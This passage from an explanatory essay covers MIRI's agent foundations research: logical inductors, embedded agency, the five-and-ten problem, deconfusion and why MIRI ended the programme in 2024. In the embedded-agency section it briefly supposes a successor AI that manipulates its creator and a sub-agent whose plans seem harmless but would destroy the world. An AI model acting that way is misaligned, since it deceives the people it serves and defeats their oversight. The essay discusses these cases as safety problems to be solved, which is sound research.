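The trader **exploits** the market if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit, meaning that the trader risks a finite amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. A market is a **logical inductor** if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

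Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears, the trader could lose everything it has spent. After that, every share it buys is a certain gain of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once "φ or ψ" appears as a theorem, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

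### How the program finds each day's prices

The prices have to account for trades that depend on those same prices, which could make the problem unsolvable. For example, if traders could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, they would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trading rule to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price causes only a small change in the trade. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then make no trade at some price in between.

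On day *n* the program does the following:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list that includes every efficiently computable one.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks their trades so that no copy can lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
3. It adds all the trades together into one large trader, giving the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
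4. It tries one list of prices after another until it finds one at which the large trader can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The last step always succeeds because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. One can adjust the prices by raising the price of everything the large trader would buy and lowering the price of everything it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous, so by the theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what is priced at $1 and sells only what is priced at $0, so it can't make a profit. Prices close enough to these allow only a tiny gain.

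The large trader's gains over all days add up to less than $1. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the large trader would too, because it contains a budgeted copy of that trader. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

### What a logical inductor learns

A logical inductor can also assign reasonable probabilities to claims about digits of π that are too far out to compute. The Ackermann function grows so fast that no physical computer could compute its value for the inputs 4 and 4. Let the *n*th sentence be "digit number Ack(*n*, *n*) of π is a 7". Each sentence is easy to write down, and given enough days its price will settle at $0 or $1. Suppose no efficient test using the market's prices can pick out digits that are more likely than others to be 7s. Then the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 10 cents. If it kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy at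 those moments, collect $1 on about a tenth of its shares, and make 2 cents a share on average.

Most of the other theorems have proofs of the same form, which show that a trader could exploit the market if it failed to learn something.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

In the limit, the prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The price of a theorem converges to $1 and the price of a contradiction to $0. The price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly in between. If it fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents and so on, accumulating an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in total.

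**Timely learning.** Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for any given input is to run the program on it. The day-*n* price of "on input *n* the output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the program takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

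**Self-trust.** A logical inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability for that sentence being above *p*, is at least about *p*. This is relevant to Vingean reflection, where Gödel's theorem was the obstacle. A logical inductor can learn from experience that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to any length one can compute, but it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

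Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they and earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the program to have two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten others followed. This is good evidence that the definition captures something general about reasoning. No program could have all 17, since some are incompatible.

### What the theorems leave out

By the three-way test, a logical inductor is a program that would run given unlimited computing power. It is closer to a real program than AIXI is, because it computes each day's prices in a finite number of steps. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but don't give a figure. It depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices, which they leave open. They also prove that no computable formula can give the time needed for the price of a given theorem to come within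 a given distance of $1. Such a formula would let us decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do.

A more basic weakness is that the theorems guarantee almost nothing about the prices on any particular day. If someone replaced the prices on the first trillion days with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that on day 17 prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists further gaps in the theory, which sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task needs.

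Logical inductors pose two more problems for agent design. First, a logical inductor works through everything in a fixed order, so it can't be directed to the questions that matter for a decision. Second, it has no guarantees about logical counterfactuals. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A logical inductor may have equally sensible conditional probabilities before a proof appears, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove that it does. In the limit, it assigns probability zero to the theorem being false. Dai's missing subroutine has to handle suppositions of this kind.

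### Later work on bounded reasoners

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) extends the approach from beliefs to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, each time choosing an option and estimating the reward. Efficiently computable hypotheses compete to guide it by recommending options and predicting their rewards. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, and may reject one only if the actual rewards fall short of its predictions. Such agents learn to value a bet on a remote digit of π at its average payoff. The theory also offers a justification for playing a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others'. The agent learns by trying options and observing the rewards, which avoids logical counterfactuals but offers little help with a decision that arises only once.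 The paper leaves open whether the theory can improve real systems.

Recent uses are also theoretical. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces logical induction just after FairBot, which has no way to treat an unproved statement as probable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that learn about one another. Its predictors consult an oracle whose answers must match what the predictors would compute with the oracle's help. The paper handles this circularity with a fixed-point argument, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for prices.

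### Agents inside the world they reason about

Logical uncertainty is one of several difficulties that arise because a real agent is part of its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) explain these difficulties through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and he can hold every game he might be playing in his mind. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is this kind of agent.

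Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is an **embedded agent**, which means she has no fixed channels for input and output, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four overlapping problems.

**Decision theory.** Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and pick the press with the best result. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is a fact about the world and she will make only one.

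**Embedded world-models.** Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules some of them out. Emmy's mind is too small to hold even one complete and correct description of her world, so the true world isn't on her list. When the truth is missing from the list, a reasoner's beliefs may never settle, even in a simple case. Suppose she believes that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, but the coin is fair. However many flips she sees, she will keep swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

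**Robust delegation.** Emmy may want to build a more intelligent successor to pursue her goals. The successor has to learn those goals from her, but it could manipulate her, and she may describe the world in the wrong terms.

**Subsystem alignment.** An agent that wants to save the world might create a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent could propose plans that seem only to make money but would also destroy the world. An agent can also create a sub-agent with different goals by accident, if it searches a large space of possible programs and some of them pursue their own goals.

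### How a program can talk itself into taking $5

The five-and-ten problem shows why the first of these is hard. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write both the agent, A, and its universe, U, as short programs that can refer to each other's code:

```
A():  spend a long time looking for a proof that
          "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
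          where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
      if you find one with x greater than y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent always takes $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it takes $10 unless it can prove that $5 is better. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and return 5.
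2. The universe then also returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because A() = 10 is false and in logic a false statement implies anything.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The proof is correct. It shows that taking $10 would leave the agent with nothing, which is true only because the agent doesn't take $10. More thinking won't help, since the agent found the proof through a long search. Löb's theorem makes two FairBots cooperate in much the same way, but here it leads the agent to get an easy decision wrong.

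The program slightly favours $5, because it takes $10 only when its search fails. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that treats the two bills alike and acts on the first proof it finds about both. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10 in this simple universe. But misleading proofs can be short, and they hardly get longer as the universe becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated universe the agent may find a misleading proof first.

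Probabilities don't remove the problem either. If an agent is certain it won't take the $10, it gives that action a probability of zero, so calculating what would happen if it did take the $10 means dividing zero by zero. Replacing the proof search with a logical inductor avoids the certainty, but as Garrabrant pointed out in 2017, the agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take. If it undervalues one of them, it may never correct the mistake.

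### Attempts at a formal answer

*Embedded Agency* surveys obstacles, and most of what it describes cannot yet be stated as a program. Researchers have since tried to formalise parts of it. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, represent an agent as a table of its options against the environment's, with the resulting world in each cell. This makes it possible to compare different ways of drawing the boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the same year, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and has the agent plan for the worst one. A hypothesis can then describe only part of the world, which helps when a complete description would be too large for the agent to hold.

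*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries the most direct way of embedding AIXI, letting it predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail but hadn't proved it. The paper finds few useful guarantees for the agent's predictions of its own actions, so it analyses them in the worst case.

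### Deconfusion

By 2018 MIRI called the goal of this work **deconfusion**, which Soares defines in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, when he was ten, he was confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he wasn't, because Georg Cantor and others had worked out better concepts that he could learn.

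Soares writes that the point of solving problems like embedded agency is to clarify ideas such as "alignment" and "optimization" so that later developers can understand their problem, not to learn directly how to build an aligned AI. He judges logical induction by the same standard, calling it an interesting hint about why people say "probably" in mathematics but not a full answer to how such reasoning works.

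Deconfusion keeps much of executable philosophy. It still has a deadline, since Soares thinks haste is essential, and it still aims to remove a confusion instead of defending a position on it. MIRI's new projects in 2018 also involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions. But deconfusion has a weaker requirement that the answer itself be useful in writing a program. Yudkowsky's imaginary chess programmer finds out that an analysis is empty when he reaches the module he can't write, but someone who merely feels less confused may never find out. Soares accepts that, for now, the case that MIRI's results reduce confusion rests mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

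His historical examples could be put to a firmer test. Cantor's concepts came with definitions and theorems that other mathematicians could check, and James Clerk Maxwell turned Michael Faraday's intuitions about electromagnetism into equations. Logical induction passes this kind of test, and so does the five-and-ten program, which is a precise demonstration that a natural design fails. Much of the rest of *Embedded Agency* can be judged only by the weaker test of whether it helps people think more clearly.

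## Why MIRI stopped this research, and how its results have been judged

MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations in June 2024, nine and a half years after it announced the agenda. In December 2020, Soares wrote that a different research programme, which MIRI had started in 2017 and ran alongside agent foundations, had "largely failed". People sometimes mistakenly date the end of agent foundations to that statement.

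### Changes of plan, 2016 to 2024

In July 2016, MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning, in *New paper*. It planned to divide its research time about equally between this agenda and agent foundations. The second agenda was meant for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and is developed directly from existing learning systems. One of its eight problems concerns a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether the cat counts as food. The robot could ask a person when it is unsure, or it could assume that doubtful things aren't food, but nobody had a formal account of the second kind of caution.

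The 2017 programme grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers by small amounts to reduce its errors, and the resulting system is hard to understand. MIRI wanted a method that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. Soares reported in 2018 that MIRI's researchers wrote much of their experimental software in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Good engineers could speed up this work, whereas agent foundations had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI kept the results private by default, for fear of hastening dangerous AI.

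Soares said that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the 2017 programme to make it their main work, partly because it was going too slowly given how soon smarter-than-human AI might arrive (MIRI, 2020). He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders could hardly tell either, since MIRI had not released the technical details.

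In the same update, MIRI named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, both closely tied to the problems of embedded agency, as its most interesting public work of the year. A MIRI employee said in an online discussion that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 programme, not agent foundations. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for better plans and supported both lines of research on a smaller scale.

MIRI (2023) then announced that technical research as a whole was no longer its top priority, and in January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and communications first. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to the *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements. Policymakers and the public had taken warnings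 of extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. One staff member dissented in Bourgon's announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with agent foundations could inform safety standards.

### The team's departure and the question of a pause

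In a later newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work", but Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become pessimistic about this kind of research "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that used MIRI's charitable status to receive donations, but decided on a complete separation.

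MIRI was in effect enforcing executable philosophy's deadline. It did not claim that the team's theorems were wrong or its questions misguided.

A reader of the newsletter objected that the benefit of pausing AI development is the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor research on problems that would take that time to solve. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He himself thought it better for the research to exist than not. His reply suggests that the leaders doubted the agenda itself, as well as whether it could be finished in time.

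Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason not to expect much from a pause alone. They believed that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting alignment. The reader had anticipated this too, pointing out that smarter people would presumably benefit from as much earlier work as possible. MIRI's position is consistent if its leaders thought the team's work would be of little use even to those people, but that is a harsher judgement than the one they announced.

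In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The discussions that led to this decision, and then his search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. He also felt somewhat burned out by secret research. People at MIRI had always assumed something would happen if they made a good enough discovery, but he was never sure what. He thought secrecy slowed research considerably by cutting off feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed.

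### Work since the departure

Demski has continued the research on his own. He mainly asks when an agent that can change itself or create another agent will preserve the properties that make it safe. This question developed from the problem of Vingean reflection in the 2014 agenda. He also asks when humans can justifiably trust an AI.

In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski describes two papers on the subject. In the 2024 paper, self-modifying actions are a special class with known effects that always work as intended. In the 2025 paper, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. This is closer to the situation of an embedded agent, which can damage itself unintentionally, though Demski considers the paper only an incremental improvement. Grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and he has asked for money for 2027 on Manifund, a funding website. He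 also mentors researchers at MATS, an AI safety training programme, where he argues that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety.

The field remains small. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The conference was planned for about 35 attendees and was to be the third in a series organised by the research group Iliad. AI companies have shown little interest. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers agent foundations under "safety by design", a category with only two company papers.

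### The quality of the mathematics

Open Philanthropy, a funder that was considering a large grant to MIRI, carried out the most thorough outside assessment in 2016. It reviewed five results from the previous 18 months, which MIRI had chosen as especially noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the other was about how a program can reason reliably about computations like its own. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, examined the written work.

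Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The main exception was a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in HOL, a working system for checking proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

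The review covered only part of the agenda, and none of the five results was about decision theory. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, partly to avoid judging MIRI's earlier collaborations with Christiano. Logical induction, one of the five, was still unpublished. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, and Christiano reviewed it after a presentation, but no outside academic did.

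MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable. It had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions. But it pointed out that two papers whose results the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction.

Open Philanthropy became more favourable to MIRI's research after a machine-learning researcher whom it considered outstanding wrote a very positive review of logical induction. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, which MIRI described as by far the largest contribution it had received. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, but now saw a much stronger case that it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. In 2019, it granted another $2,652,500 over two years,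 and its view of the pros and cons was much the same.

One reviewer's enthusiasm is limited evidence, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant on that basis alone. Still, the change shows that the 2016 review was a poor guide to what the work on logical uncertainty would produce, though it was less clearly wrong about whether that work would make AI safer.

### Usefulness for AI safety

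Open Philanthropy's advisers largely agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In 2017 Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours studying the agenda, agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory descriptions of how an AI should reason. But he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design, explain or repair a real AI system. The closest example he found was two accomplished researchers who considered AIXI a useful source of inspiration. He also worried that a practical approximation to MIRI's ideal might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

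Dewey thought that if people did little other alignment research, there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help them build aligned AI. He lowered this to 10% because he expected other research to make the theory unnecessary. He preferred to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to consult people when it is unsure. He still thought a 10% chance justified some funding for MIRI's approach, since few others would pay for it.

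Dewey also counted AI researchers' lack of interest against the theory. He thought MIRI's distance from universities and its unusual style of writing explained why few philosophers had taken up its decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy. But he didn't think they explained the response to the rest of the work, because the 2016 reviewers had described the papers accurately and thoughtfully and most still weren't impressed.

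Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mainly combined ideas the field already used. He thought Turing, Shannon and Bayes were better examples of useful theory. He also compared a mistake in the early design of an AI to a decision made in the early 1970s about the programming language C. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start, and this small choice still causes security flaws. The example shows that early decisions can cause lasting problems, but it gives little support to a search for new foundations, because the safer alternative was already known.

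Dewey asked which foreseeable failures the research would prevent. Soares answered that research problems usually didn't match specific failures in a simple way. He expected that a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for example, would make AI easier to understand in general, which would help with deception, unstable goals and other problems at once. This is a reasonable argument for basic science, but it makes the research's success hard to judge. Meanwhile, AI has advanced through deep learning, the path on which the advisers expected agent foundations to help least.

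Supporters have also disagreed about how the research is supposed to help. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, distinguish four arguments:

- **Incidental utility.** The research teaches us something relevant to safety, whether or not other research would teach us more. Wei Dai, for example, argues that decision theory can reveal how an AI's way of deciding might go wrong. He has also warned that such research could speed up AI in general, and gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.
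- **Deconfusion.** Nobody can align an advanced AI while deeply confused about what agency and reasoning are, so clearer concepts would help even without a finished theory. Several people at MIRI have made this argument. Critics reply that experiments on machine learning also reduce confusion, and that an imprecise theory can't support the long chain of inferences from ideal agents to real systems.
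- **Precise specification.** A theory of rationality could be exact enough for people to build an aligned AI from the ground up. Demski expects that people will eventually be able to build agents this way. Christiano suspects that the details of good reasoning are too messy for such a theory.
- **Prediction.** A theory could be exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do, even one whose workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made this argument, but the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has made it.

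They express the difference between the last two in logical notation, where P(*x*) means that we can understand and predict the behaviour of an AI system *x*. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(*x*) true for at least one advanced system (∃*x* P(*x*)), whereas prediction needs one that makes it true for all of them (∀*x* P(*x*)).

Precise specification is the argument closest to executable philosophy, because the work would end in a program. It is also one of the arguments that Dewey's doubts weaken most. They affect deconfusion less because it doesn't require anyone to implement the theory.

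### Whether the method failed

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who worked on agent foundations and co-wrote the 2016 machine-learning agenda, describes executable philosophy as an attempt to extend formal ideas such as Bayesian probability into a complete account of how to reason and act. She thinks MIRI made some progress, notably with logical induction, but didn't come close to completing the account. Now that MIRI has closed the team, she considers the agenda "unambiguously a failed project". She had thought failure likely since around 2017, when MIRI became more secretive.

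Taylor offers two possible explanations. MIRI's starting ideas may have been mostly correct, and the fault lay in its plan to have a small team of talented mathematicians and computer scientists complete them. Or the ideas may have been wrong enough that the project needs to start from a different philosophy. She also discusses the writer David Chapman's view that no formal system can capture all of good reasoning, because people need judgement to decide which system suits a situation. Taylor accepts this as a description of the present but not as a permanent limit.

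Several readers denied that MIRI's failure refutes executable philosophy. One argued that Yudkowsky's main claim is that nobody can build an aligned AI without turning philosophy into ideas a computer can run, and that this could still be true. Another pointed out that people have been trying to reduce reasoning to mathematics since at least Turing's time, so ten years at one institute is a small test. A third thought a team of about ten people had done far better than one would naively expect. Another asked whether MIRI had ever tried to solve philosophical problems for their own sake. Taylor answered that decision theory and logical uncertainty are philosophical problems regardless of why people study them, and that very few people still work on them.

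The readers are right that one team's closure is weak evidence about whether philosophy can be made precise enough to program. Taylor's case is stronger on the deadline, which is part of Yudkowsky's definition, because MIRI's own leaders concluded that the work would not produce significant results in time. The first reader's defence also has a weakness, because if every failure to produce a usable theory shows only that the work is unfinished, no amount of failure could count against the method.

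Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, disagrees with Taylor about the team's record. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. Speaking for himself, Sabien called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had also been the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. He gave his own impressions but no measure of success, and he agreed that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI.
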